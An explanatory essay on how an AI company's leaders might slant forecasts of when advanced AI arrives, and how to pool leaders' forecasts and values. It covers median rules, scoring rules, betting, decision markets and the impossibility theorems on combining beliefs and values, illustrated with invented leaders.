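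Euro governments already over the 3% deficit limit were the most optimistic. The optimistic bias in their one-year forecasts was about 1.7% of GDP larger than in those of European countries outside the euro with deficits over 3%. Part of the gap arose because the 2009 crisis hit these euro countries especially hard. The bias was also larger in longer-range forecasts, averaging 0.5% of GDP one year ahead and 2.4% three years ahead across 17 European countries. Forecasts of advanced AI in the 2030s leave at least as much room for wishful thinking and will take longer to check.

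### Slanting to please an audience

Employers can reward slanted forecasts without asking for them. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed roughly 12,000 stock analysts at 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious house. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were often more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Optimistic forecasts help a brokerage sell shares. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer was bringing to market, avoiding a move down depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

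A forecaster with no stake in the decision may still slant a forecast to look well informed. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) explains why. Suppose everyone expects 2% economic growth, and an economist's private evidence alone points to 4%. Giving the two equal weight, the economist expects 3%. An observer who hears "3%" can work out that the private evidence pointed to 4%, and will later judge the economist by how close 4% was to actual growth. Since the economist expects growth of 3%, they would like the observer to think their evidence pointed to 3%. They can give that impression by reporting 2.5%, halfway between 2% and 3%.

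Once observers expect this shading, they stop taking the exact numbers at face value. In the model, the economist can then credibly tell them only which direction the private evidence points, not how strong it is.

Competition has the opposite effect and encourages bold forecasts. If only the best forecaster gets attention, few others will share the credit for a bold forecast that comes true. Marinovic and colleagues estimated whether the motive to conform or to stand out was stronger among economists who forecast US growth for *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004. The economists gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that would have made their forecasts most accurate. They may have been competing for attention, but they may also have been overconfident in their own information.

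Seniority may also slant forecasts. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (1995) found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. Hong and Kubik describe earlier research which found that young stock analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after a bold forecast. A company might therefore get an exaggerated forecast from its founder and cautious ones from its junior researchers.

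Some people misreport even in a laboratory. In an experiment by Debrah Meloso, Salvatore Nunnari and Marco Ottaviani, which Newswise summarized, each forecaster saw the outer color of a ball, which might not match its hidden core, and reported the outer color to an evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core, and the forecaster earned more if the evaluator thought the forecaster had been well informed. When six of every ten cores were blue, the misreporting rate was 51%. When eight of ten were blue, it rose to 63%, because a forecaster who saw orange could look better informed by saying "blue". People seem to slant their reports more when they can side with a strong consensus.

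These studies cover central bankers, governments, economists, stock analysts and laboratory volunteers. None examined AI organizations, and none is evidence that any AI leader has slanted a forecast. Leaders of an AI company could have motives to slant a forecast in either direction, since an early date may attract investors and recruits and a late one may reassure regulators.

### A rule that A can't push

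The *pointwise median* is the median of the leaders' cumulative forecasts for each date. It is 0.30 for the end of 2027 and 0.70 for the end of 2030. If A reports 0.75 for 2027, or even 1, the median stays at 0.30 because A's original forecast was already above it. A could change it only by reporting less than 0.30, which would lower the median when A wants to raise it.

Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, call this property *level-strategyproofness*. For any date, a leader whose true probability that the milestone arrives by then is above the group's figure cannot raise that figure by misreporting, and a leader whose true probability is below it cannot lower it. This must hold for every date, so it protects the company even if the leaders don't know which date the board will care about.

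Laraki and Varloot identify every rule with this property, building on a theorem about voting by the economist Hervé Moulin. If the rule also treats everyone equally, adopts any forecast that all the leaders share and rules out whatever they all rule out, then for three leaders it must have this form:

group's figure for a date = median of A's, B's and C's figures for that date, p and q

Here p and q are *phantom votes*, fixed numbers between 0 and 1 that the company chooses before anyone reports. With n leaders there are n − 1 of them. (Without the requirement about ruling things out, the phantoms can rise from one date to the next.) These are some of the possible choices:

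| Phantom votes | What the company gets | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The middle forecast | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0 and 0 | The lowest forecast | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 1 | The highest forecast | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | The proportional rule | 0.33 | 0.67 |

No choice of phantoms produces the average of the leaders' forecasts. Laraki and Varloot prove that a level-strategyproof rule that also meets eventwise independence must always adopt one particular person's forecast. Eventwise independence forces the group to use a weighted average, and anyone with only part of the weight can pull that average toward their own view by exaggerating. The incentive to exaggerate disappears only if one person has all the weight.

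The pointwise median avoids this because it satisfies eventwise independence only for events of the form "by this date", not for periods. Suppose C's probabilities change from 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. Nobody has changed their probability for 2028 to 2030, but the group's probability for those years falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

### Why the median is just B's forecast

B's forecast is the median for both dates because A's chances are higher and C's are lower. When one of three leaders is consistently earlier than the other two and another is consistently later, the median is always the third leader's forecast. If C's chance had fallen between A's and B's for one date, the median would have used C's forecast for that date and B's for the other.

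The company then loses whatever A and C know about the size of the risk. The median would stay at 0.30 if A saw a startling test result and honestly raised their forecast from 0.60 to 0.95, or if C discovered that the whole approach was failing and lowered theirs to 0.001. The average would move in both cases.

Laraki and Varloot propose the proportional rule as a remedy. If each leader were certain of a different date, the median would put all the probability on the middle date, while the proportional rule would give each date a one-third chance. They prove that it is the only level-strategyproof rule that does this. The rule can also weight leaders unequally, though its result can be more sensitive to the weights than an average is. Giving A half the weight and the others a quarter each produces a 50% chance for the end of 2027, compared with 39% for the weighted average.

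The proportional rule can assign no probability to periods in which every leader thinks the milestone could arrive. Suppose each leader spreads the probability for a period evenly over it, starting in January 2027. The group's cumulative forecast follows A's until it reaches one-third in late July 2027, then stays flat until B's also reaches one-third at the end of March 2028. The company would report no chance of the milestone arriving in those eight months, although A puts the chance at 29%, B at about 17% and C at about 4%. A second flat stretch begins in autumn 2030 and could last for decades, until C's forecast reaches two-thirds. Laraki and Varloot don't think this is a problem when a decision depends only on the chance by a single date, but it plainly is one for hiring or research plans that run over several years.

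The simple average would also be about 33%, matching the proportional rule, if all three leaders exaggerated as much as they needed to. Suppose each wants the group's figure to match their own belief. A reports 100% and C reports 0%. B wants 30%, but the average would be above that even if B reported 0%, so B reports 0% too, and the average is about 33%. The proportional rule produces the same figure from honest reports, which the company can keep and learn from.

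### What the guarantee doesn't cover

When the rule for combining forecasts is level-strategyproof, leaders do best by reporting the forecast they want the group to hold. This matches their true belief only if they want the group to share that belief.

B, whose forecast is the median, may still slant it. Suppose B believes the chance is 0.30 but wants the security team to have the money. If B reports 0.36, the median becomes 0.36 and the money goes to the security team. Under the median, B rather than A has this power, and can set the company's figure anywhere between 0.05 and 0.60. A could also offer B a favor in return for a higher report.

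Adding forecasters would reduce B's influence on the median. If two outsiders reported 0.20 and 0.34, the median of the five forecasts would still be 0.30, but B could move it only between 0.20 and 0.34, so B couldn't push it past 0.35.

The guarantee also depends on how leaders judge whether the group's forecast is close to theirs. It holds if they compare cumulative forecasts date by date. If they instead add up the differences between the probabilities for each period, it still holds with three periods. With four or more, Laraki and Varloot show that the only rules that protect against both kinds of leader and rule out whatever everyone rules out are those that always follow one person.

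Finally, although the median gives A no reason to lie, it also gives A hardly any reason to be accurate, because reports of 0.31, 0.60 and 0.99 would all produce the same 2027 figure. If A reports carelessly as a result, the company's forecasting record gets worse.

### Paying for accuracy

A *proper scoring rule* gives leaders a direct reason to be honest, because their expected reward is highest when they report their true probability. Suppose the company offers each leader a bonus of $100,000, minus $100,000 times the squared error of their forecast for the end of 2027. A believes the probability is 0.60. An honest report has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A report of 0.75 has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.75² = 0.2625, which lowers A's expected bonus by $2,250.

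That is a small loss if A cares about the budget, and A can lose even less by reporting just above 0.70, which also moves the money but costs only about $1,000. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between A's report and A's real forecast, so small lies cost very little.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can completely prevent this if forecasters care about the decision and the decision depends on what they say. In their main example, a city spends on flood barriers in proportion to the average forecast of a disaster. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case distortion of the spending under the best possible scheme is

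(forecasters' total stake in the decision ÷ budget for payments) × (slope² ÷ number of forecasters)

The slope is how much spending changes for a given change in the average forecast. Doubling the payments or the number of forecasters halves the distortion, and halving the slope cuts it to a quarter. A rule that makes the budget jump when the average forecast reaches 35% has about the steepest slope possible.

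The board could instead increase the security money gradually, from nothing at an average of 20% to the full amount at 50%. Suppose the full amount is worth $9,000 to A personally. With the jump at 35%, A gains $9,000 by telling a lie that costs A $1,000. With the gradual scale, each extra point in A's report is worth $100 to A, and A does best by exaggerating by only five points. The average then rises by less than two points, and the security team is overfunded by about 6% of the full amount.

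Outsiders who try to bribe leaders to slant their forecasts are easier to stop. A chip supplier, for instance, might want the company to expect advanced AI sooner. Wüthrich and colleagues show that paying forecasters enough for accuracy can make such bribes a waste of money.

With scoring, however, the company can pay for the 2027 forecast in a year but must wait until 2040 to settle a forecast about that year, and A may have left long before then. Scoring works with any number of forecasters, even one, if the company rewards each person for their own accuracy. A prize for the most accurate of the three would again tempt them to make bold forecasts.

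### Scoring without waiting for the answer

*Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting what other capable forecasters will say. If everyone else is trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answers should be to work out the truth. As Hadshar describes, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method for long-run questions, but the forecasts of its superforecasters and AI experts still differed widely at the end.

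The method works poorly for A, B and C because they have already discussed their forecasts, so B could predict A's and C's answers almost perfectly without thinking about AI. It also rewards leaders for keeping quiet when they privately disagree with everyone else.

In the *Bayesian truth serum*, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Prelec reasoned that people who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it than people who don't, so an honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted.

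Suppose A, B and C say whether they expect the milestone by the end of 2030, and on average they predict that the answers will split evenly. A and B say yes and C says no. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so "yes" scores ln(0.67 / 0.50) = 0.29 and "no" scores ln(0.33 / 0.50) = −0.41. If B switched to "no", the two scores would swap. Prelec's proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that the group is large enough for one answer to make almost no difference, and that everyone starts from the same prior. The company has too few leaders to meet the first condition, and their different priors violate the second.

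Wüthrich and colleagues also know of no model of this kind that deals with forecasters who have a stake in the decision. A would still have the same reason to exaggerate.

### Betting on the date

A and C could bet. Suppose A pays C $300, and C agrees to pay A $1,000 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2027. A expects to gain $300 and C expects to gain $250. A bet like this needs only two people, and it exposes anyone who states a forecast they won't act on.

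A bet reveals less than a forecast, though. The ticket shows only that A's probability is above 0.30 and C's is below it, and a timid leader might refuse a bet they believe is good. Bets about the 2030s also tie up money for years. By then, advanced AI might have changed the economy so much that winning $1,000 no longer matters, in which case even a leader who confidently expects advanced AI early would pay less for the ticket than their forecast implies.

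Three leaders are too few for a prediction market, where many people trade bets on future events. Chen, Kash and colleagues also point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that someone who trades more than once in such a market can first mislead the others and then profit from their mistakes.

### Forecasts that change what happens

The methods that reward accuracy assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but leaders' forecasts often do. Suppose the company would respond to an average above 35% by buying computing power instead of security, and A thinks the purchase would raise the chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 from 0.60 to 0.80. If A honestly reports 0.60, the company doesn't buy, and A's expected squared error is 0.24. If A reports 0.75, the company buys, and A's expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.1625. A therefore has an incentive to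 lie even if A cares only about the accuracy bonus, and the lie makes the milestone more likely by triggering the purchase.

Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. If A's honest warning persuades the company to slow down, the milestone may not arrive in 2027, and A's forecast would then score poorly even though the warning was useful.

People who make both forecasts and decisions are also tempted to make their decisions fit their forecasts. Steil, in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, argues that when Fed members publish forecasts of their own future rate decisions, they have an incentive to vote in ways that prove those forecasts right, even when newer data have discredited them. A leader who has publicly predicted the year advanced AI will arrive and also controls the research schedule could have the same incentive. Bets strengthen it, since C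 would make money from a delay and A from a rushed announcement that AI had passed the test.

The obvious solution is to ask for separate forecasts of what happens if the company acts and if it doesn't. A *decision market* does this with two sets of tickets. The company looks at the prices, decides whether to act, and cancels all trades on the option it didn't choose.

Chen and colleagues show how a trader can exploit the cancellation of trades on the option not chosen. A manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives Developer 1 a 60% chance and Developer 2 an 80% chance, but a trader knows that the right figures are 70% and 80%. Correcting only Developer 1's price earns nothing, because the manager will still hire Developer 2 and cancel the trades on Developer 1. So the trader raises Developer 1's price to 70% and pushes Developer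 2's price below that. The manager then hires Developer 1, and the trader profits from the correction and loses nothing on the false trades, which are cancelled.

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* identifies the two features that make this possible: some trades become void, and the prices determine which ones.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy for each prediction only if every action always has some chance of being chosen. The market then divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. If the company gave the less attractive action a 5% chance, the market would multiply the scores for forecasts about that action by 20 whenever the company took it. Lowering that chance would make the company less likely to take the less attractive action, but it would raise the multiplier and the most the company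 could lose.

No sensible board would leave its security to a lottery, even at 5%. A board with a single adviser doesn't need a lottery, because a suitable scoring rule can get the adviser to name the best action honestly even if the board always follows the advice. For groups, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes three mechanisms that score people against a proxy instead of the final outcome, so the decision needn't be random. But a company would have to find a good proxy for the arrival of advanced AI. The results of Chen and colleagues also assume that forecasters don't care which action the company takes, but A, B and C do.

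| Method | Dates in the 2030s | Only three forecasters | Forecasts that change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rule | Pays too late | Works | Can reward steering the decision |
| Reciprocal scoring | Pays at once | Leaders can guess one another's answers | Doesn't score the outcome, but leaders can still slant to get a decision |
| Bayesian truth serum | Pays at once | One answer can reverse the scores | Same as reciprocal scoring |
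| Bets | Pay too late, perhaps in a very different economy | Work for a pair, but reveal only a range | Give people money for hastening or delaying the milestone |
| Pointwise median | Needs no outcome | Gives the middle leader control | Fails if the middle leader wants a particular decision |

### Signs that someone may be slanting

A slanted forecast often conflicts with the same person's other answers. During the discussion, A gave a 70% chance that AI will triple the pace of the company's research by the end of June 2027, and A's 0.60 rests partly on that figure. To report 0.75 without changing the forecast for either result, A would have to be certain that the pace will triple. The company can ask A about this now, and by July 2027 it will know whether the pace tripled.

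Forecasts that cluster just on the convenient side of a threshold are also suspicious, as with the euro countries' deficits. The same is true when a leader changes a forecast shortly before a budget meeting but can't name any new evidence, or gives investors a higher number than the one in the private record.

None of this proves that A slanted the forecasts. Stock analysts tend to start with high forecasts and lower them as the date approaches, and researchers long treated this as a sign of bad incentives. *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* found the same pattern among forecasters of the whole US economy, who have strong reasons to be unbiased. Their early forecasts run high because downturns are harder to forecast than upturns. The coordinator should start by asking A what changed, since A may have a good answer.

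### Cheap safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to collect forecasts on a regular schedule, before anyone proposes a decision that depends on them. A leader can't slant a forecast to reach a threshold, such as 35%, that nobody has mentioned yet. The board should also choose its threshold before seeing the forecasts, or it will be tempted to pick one that gives the decision it wants.

The company can easily calculate the pointwise median alongside the average. If the leaders report honestly, the median is 30% and the average is 31.7%, and neither changes the budget. After A exaggerates, the median is still 30% but the average rises to 36.7%, which puts them on opposite sides of the threshold. The board would then know that its decision depends on how far one leader's forecast is from the others, and could examine A's reasons before spending anything.

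Adding three forecasters with no stake in the budget would cut the effect of A's extra 15 points on the average from five points to 2.5. It would also give the board forecasts to compare with the leaders'. Frankel and Schreger found less bias in euro countries that had an independent institution to provide budget forecasts.

Asking leaders to share their evidence should also help. In *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng studied a random change that gave investors faster and cheaper access to companies' official filings. The change made stock analysts' forecasts less optimistic, less bold and more accurate, plausibly because people slant their forecasts less when their audience can check the evidence.

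The evidence on anonymity is mixed. Lin reports in *Anonymous Forecasts* that when Thomson Reuters made some of its analysts' research anonymous, those analysts became less optimistic and more accurate than the ones who still used their names. But forecasts in the best-known anonymous survey of US economists are even more spread out than those in the *Business Week* survey. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that forecasters may just submit the numbers they have already prepared for the public. *Biased surveys* estimates that the honest beliefs of respondents to the anonymous survey are 30% to 100% less spread out than their posted forecasts.

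Small bonuses for accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months are worth having, mainly because they build a track record. But they won't outweigh a budget that A badly wants, so A also needs an honest way to ask for the money. A may think a 30% chance already justifies the spending. If the board will listen to an argument for a lower threshold, A has much less reason to report 75%.

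## When leaders differ about values as well as dates

Even if every leader reports an honest forecast, a company can't choose a plan from forecasts alone. It also needs to know how good or bad each plan would be if advanced AI came early or late, and its leaders may disagree about that too.

In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each of a plan's possible outcomes by its probability, adds up the results to get the plan's *expected value*, and picks the plan with the highest. The natural way for a company to apply this is to pool its leaders' forecasts, pool their values separately, and choose the plan with the highest expected value. This separates arguments about facts from arguments about aims, so the best forecasters needn't also decide what the company wants. But the procedure can reject a plan that every leader supports.

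### A plan that the leaders support and the averages reject

Suppose D and E run a second invented company and are voting on a crash programme to build the world's most capable AI. D thinks advanced AI will very likely arrive early and, if it does, wants the company at the front, where it can influence safety standards. If AI arrives late, D thinks the programme will have spent money needed for years of research. E thinks AI will very likely arrive late, and that the programme would then produce useful products without any emergency. If AI arrives early, E thinks a race would leave too little time to make the technology safe.

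Having no programme counts as zero.

| | Chance of early arrival | Value if early | Value if late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | +1 | −2 | +0.7 |
| E | 0.1 | −2 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Averages | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

D's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. E's is also 0.7, with the probabilities and values for early and late AI swapped, so both vote yes. But averaging their probabilities and their values gives an expected value of −0.5, which means a no. Pooling their probabilities by another rule would give the same result, because the averaged value is −0.5 whether AI comes early or late.

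D's vote combines D's forecast with D's values, and E's vote combines E's forecast with E's values. Each gives 0.7. The averages also combine D's forecast with E's values and E's forecast with D's values. Each of these gives −1.7, so either leader would strongly oppose the programme if they believed the other's forecast. The mean of all four values is −0.5.

The same thing can happen to A, B and C, whose forecasts are closer together. They give chances of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30 that AI will match top experts by the end of 2030. Suppose A has D's values, C has E's, and B values the programme at +1 if the milestone comes by then and −1 if it doesn't. They expect values of +0.7, +0.4 and +0.1 respectively, so all three vote for the programme. But with averaged values, it scores −0.24 under the linear pool and −0.23 under the geometric pool.

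Averaging values also requires a common scale, because one point may not mean as much to D as to E. One solution is to rescale each person's values so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. D and E already have equal ranges, so rescaling wouldn't save the programme.

### What the theorems rule out

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that no clever choice of averages avoids this conflict. They assume four things about the group's procedure:

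- The group's forecast depends only on the members' forecasts.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all members have the same forecast, the group adopts it.
- The group never picks a plan if everyone prefers another available one. Economists call this *Pareto optimality*.

The only ways of combining forecasts that satisfy all four conditions are "dictatorial", which in this theorem means that the group's probabilities are always those of one particular member, whatever the others believe. That member needn't be the boss or the best forecaster.

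Letting one person set the forecast isn't enough to preserve the result of the vote. If D and E's company used D's 0.9 but still averaged their values, the programme would score −0.5. To approve it, the company would have to give D's values more than about 71% of the weight. If E cared ten times as much about the outcome, with values of −20 and +10, even 90% wouldn't be enough. The problem comes from pairing one leader's forecast with the other's values. Both such pairings disappear only if the same person supplies all of the forecast and all of the values.

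Hylland and Zeckhauser sought a procedure that works for any group. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) found much the same obstacle for a single group with fixed beliefs and values, so designing a procedure for a company's particular leaders may not avoid it. If the group must choose by expected value and follow every unanimous strict preference, it has to copy some member's probabilities or some member's values.

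A stronger version of the Pareto requirement rules out even that option, because it also requires the group to prefer a plan when one member prefers it and the rest are indifferent. If the dictator is one of the indifferent members, copying the dictator's indifference would break the rule.

These results need the members to differ enough in both beliefs and values. If D and E had the same forecast, they could average their values without ever overruling a unanimous vote. If they had the same values, they could safely use the linear pool for their forecasts. (The geometric pool could still overrule them in rare cases, because it can change a probability that everyone agrees on.)

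In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved a two-person version, which is the closest to D and E's position. If two people differ in both their probabilities and their values, the only expected-value rankings that keep all the strict preferences they share are each person's own.

The proofs apply the Pareto requirement twice. They first apply it to choices where everyone agrees on the odds of the outcomes, or everyone ranks the outcomes the same way. Following unanimous votes on those choices forces the group to use something like weighted averages. They then apply it to a choice like the crash programme, where opposed beliefs and opposed values happen to produce the same vote. A group using the averages would reject that choice unless one person has all the weight.

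### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that the second kind of vote shouldn't bind anyone. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modern neighbor. Some of the poor country's people want their old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge only to add a little convenience. Mongin calls their unanimous vote for the bridge *spurious unanimity* because they agree on the action but not on the reasons for it.

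Mongin argues that whoever decides for a group needs a reason, and that a bare preference isn't one. The reasons must come from the members, but here the members' reasons contradict each other, so the decision-maker has no basis for following the vote. He adds that there is no basis for doing the opposite either.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example of the same point. Two gentlemen are considering a duel, and each values winning at +1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. Fighting is worthwhile only for someone who thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each believes his is at least 85%, so both want to fight. They can't both be right, and if they shared any forecast, at least one would prefer to call off the duel.

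Leaders who disagree about both probabilities and values can still prefer the same plan. Suppose D thinks an event more likely than not, E thinks it less likely than not, and they rank two outcomes in opposite orders. Both will prefer a plan that delivers D's favorite if the event happens and E's favorite if it doesn't over the reverse plan. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of expected value, any difference in probabilities, however small, produces infinitely many such plans.

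### Which unanimous votes should count

If spurious unanimity causes the impossibility, a group could follow unanimous votes only when they are not spurious. In 2004, Gilboa and his two colleagues proposed a restricted Pareto condition that applies only to choices where all members give every possible outcome the same probability. They proved that a group meets this condition exactly when its forecast and its values are both linear combinations of the members'. The condition therefore supports the natural procedure, provided the company uses the linear pool.

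It may seem odd that a condition about agreed probabilities says anything about how to settle disagreements. But suppose everyone gives some event a probability of one-half. They are then all indifferent between a prize if it happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event one-half. When there are enough events of this kind, only a linear combination of the members' forecasts can match all of them. (Further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights, or giving one person all the weight.)

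The 2004 paper was also written for a political reason. A president who believed that nobody could combine everyone's preferences might feel excused from trying to represent them. A chief executive could misuse the impossibility theorems in the same way.

The restricted condition gives A, B and C little direct help with their votes, because they disagree about the probability of each of the three periods. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a test that covers more of the choices a company faces. A unanimous vote counts if everyone would still support the plan under some single forecast. Nobody has to hold that forecast, and it needn't lie between the members' own.

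Two of their examples illustrate the test. In one, Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two-thirds and Bill at one-third, so both are glad to bet, but no shared forecast could make both sides of the bet attractive. In the other, Agnes, a computer scientist, gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but can't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, gives it 30% and puts up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above one in six, and Agnes would take the deal at 30% as readily as at 90%, so the deal doesn't depend on the difference between their forecasts.

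The crash programme fails this test because D supports it only if the chance of early arrival is above two-thirds, and E supports it only if that chance is below one-third.

To apply the test, the company needs to know only what the leaders want, not what they believe, so a slanted forecast can't affect the result, though a slanted account of their values still could. The test is deliberately lenient, so a plan could pass because of a forecast that no leader takes seriously. One stricter version requires the shared forecast to lie within the range of the leaders' actual forecasts. Another requires each leader to support the plan under every other leader's forecast as well as their own.

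### A range instead of a single forecast

A leader who gives a probability of 0.30 may hold a less precise belief than that. C might consider any probability of advanced AI by the end of 2030 between 0.20 and 0.60 plausible, and support a plan only if it looks better than the alternative throughout that range. If the plan looks better at one end and worse at the other, C has no settled opinion about which to choose.

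In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) ask what a group can do if its members think this way. Suppose A's range is 0.55 to 0.95 and B's is 0.50 to 0.80. All three ranges include 0.55 to 0.60. The company can then give weight to everyone's values and follow every preference that all three leaders hold throughout their own ranges, as long as its own range lies within that overlap. If each leader supports a plan throughout their own range, they all support it at 0.58, so their agreement can't depend on opposed forecasts.

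If C's range stopped at 0.50, it wouldn't overlap with A's, and the company would have to ignore at least one leader's values completely. For such cases, Danan and colleagues propose a weaker rule that requires the company to follow unanimous votes only when the leaders rank the relevant outcomes the same way. As *Robust Social Planning* (2025) summarizes the result, the group still averages its members' values, and its forecasts can be any set within the span of theirs. For A, B and C, that span would run from about 0.20 to 0.95.

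A wide range honestly reflects the leaders' uncertainty, but it often leaves the company without a decision. The crash programme is an easy case because its averaged value is negative at every forecast short of certainty. But many plans will look good at a forecast of 0.95 and bad at 0.20. To decide on those, the company needs another rule, such as scoring each plan by a weighted mix of its lowest and highest expected value across the range. The leaders then have to agree on how cautious that mix should be.

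A shared range of probabilities doesn't remove spurious unanimity either. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) consider two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the chance of an event is between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would be worth +30 to Ann if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't. For Bob, it would be worth −70 if the event happens and +30 if it doesn't. The status quo is worth zero to both.

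Neither Ann nor Bob can judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, because Ann expects +10 from the reform if the chance is 0.8, and Bob expects +10 if it is 0.2. Kurata and Nakamura ask what happens if society must then also decline to make that judgment. A society that averages values has to make it, because the averaged value of the reform is −20 whatever happens.

They prove that the problem is general. A group that respects shared hesitation can take more than one person's values into account only if those people all hold the same single probability. Otherwise one member's values decide everything, even if all members share the same range of probabilities.

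Kurata and Nakamura's repair also limits the requirement to outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. It then prevents the group from discarding too much of the leaders' uncertainty by adopting too narrow a range, whereas Danan and colleagues limit how far the range can extend. For example, if one leader's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and another's is 0.2 to 0.3, the group can't adopt 0.8 alone. Its range must include at least one number between 0.3 and 0.6.

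### Agreement that comes from ignorance

The restricted Pareto condition relies on votes where everyone gives the same probabilities. But people can agree on a probability because each lacks information the others have. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) describes this objection, which Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato earlier named *complementary ignorance*.

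A puzzle in Mongin's paper on spurious unanimity shows how it can happen. An urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then gives the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. The number is even only if both drew the same color, so someone who drew white will say 10% and someone who drew black will say 90%.

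If both say 10%, both must have drawn white, so the total is two and the true probability of "even" is 100%. The linear and geometric pools give 10%, and the multiplicative pool gives about 1%. Both people would refuse a bet on "even" at fair-coin odds, and the restricted condition would make the group refuse it too, even though the group is certain to win.

The problem disappears if the two hear each other's answers, since each can then work out what the other saw. It therefore matters more for a safety institute whose members hold confidential evidence than for A, B and C.

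Pivato and Tchouante also object to settling beliefs and values with one theorem. They see no reason why the same condition should determine both what a group should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how it should weigh its members' interests, which is a question of ethics. Franz Dietrich showed in 2021 that a similar theorem can support the geometric pool instead of the linear one, but that theorem still ties the two questions together.

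Pivato and Tchouante's own approach uses events to which almost everyone assigns nearly the same probability, even when their other beliefs differ. Two people may have very different forecasts of a number, but both will give about a 10% chance that its twentieth decimal digit is a seven. They require the group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only as choices depend on later and later digits. This requirement implies that the group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values, but it doesn't restrict the group's forecast. A company that accepts this argument can average its leaders' values and still choose the pooling rule that suits their evidence.

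### Should the company ever overrule everyone?

Nehring (2005) argues in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* that whether a formula should overrule a company's leaders when they all want the same thing depends on whose interests are at stake.

In Nehring's example, two people consider an investment that repays ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One gives the events chances of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses them. Each puts the chance of success at 9%, just below the 10% needed to break even, so neither wants to invest. But premise-based pooling gives each event a chance of 0.5, which makes success 25% likely, well above the break-even point. Both people want the same thing, so the conflict comes only from how they combine their beliefs.

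Nehring thinks the leaders should follow their unanimous vote if the money is their own. People can reasonably start from different assumptions, so their disagreement doesn't prove either is irrational. And even if one is mistaken, adults have a right to make mistakes with their own money.

Now suppose the two are trustees managing a child's money. They have no right to make mistakes at the child's expense, and their preferences matter only as evidence about what is good for the child. Nehring argues that the 25% can then be the better basis for a decision, even though both trustees reject it. Nehring acknowledges the awkward result that either of them, as sole trustee, would be right to act on 9% and decline.

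An AI company's leaders resemble the investors when they risk their own bonuses, but they are much more like the trustees when they decide how fast to build a technology that could harm people who have no vote in the company. Nehring leaves open how to handle cases that combine the two.

The case for overruling the vote is strongest when the plan does badly whatever happens. If D and E approve the crash programme, one will end up with +1 and the other with −2, whichever date turns out to be right. The vote passes only because each expects the other to get the −2. If all the signs were reversed, the leaders could unanimously reject a safety measure that would score +0.5 on average whenever AI arrived.

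Defenders of the vote can reply that this sum treats D's points and E's points as equal, which neither has agreed to. They can add that the company would be acting on a forecast of 0.5 that nobody believes, and asking two people who oppose the decision to carry it out. Treating "early" and "late" as final outcomes is also a problem. Mongin discusses a school of economists who reject unanimity about uncertain plans but accept it about outcomes. Critics of this school point out that every outcome leads to further uncertain outcomes, so it is unclear where to stop doubting people's votes.

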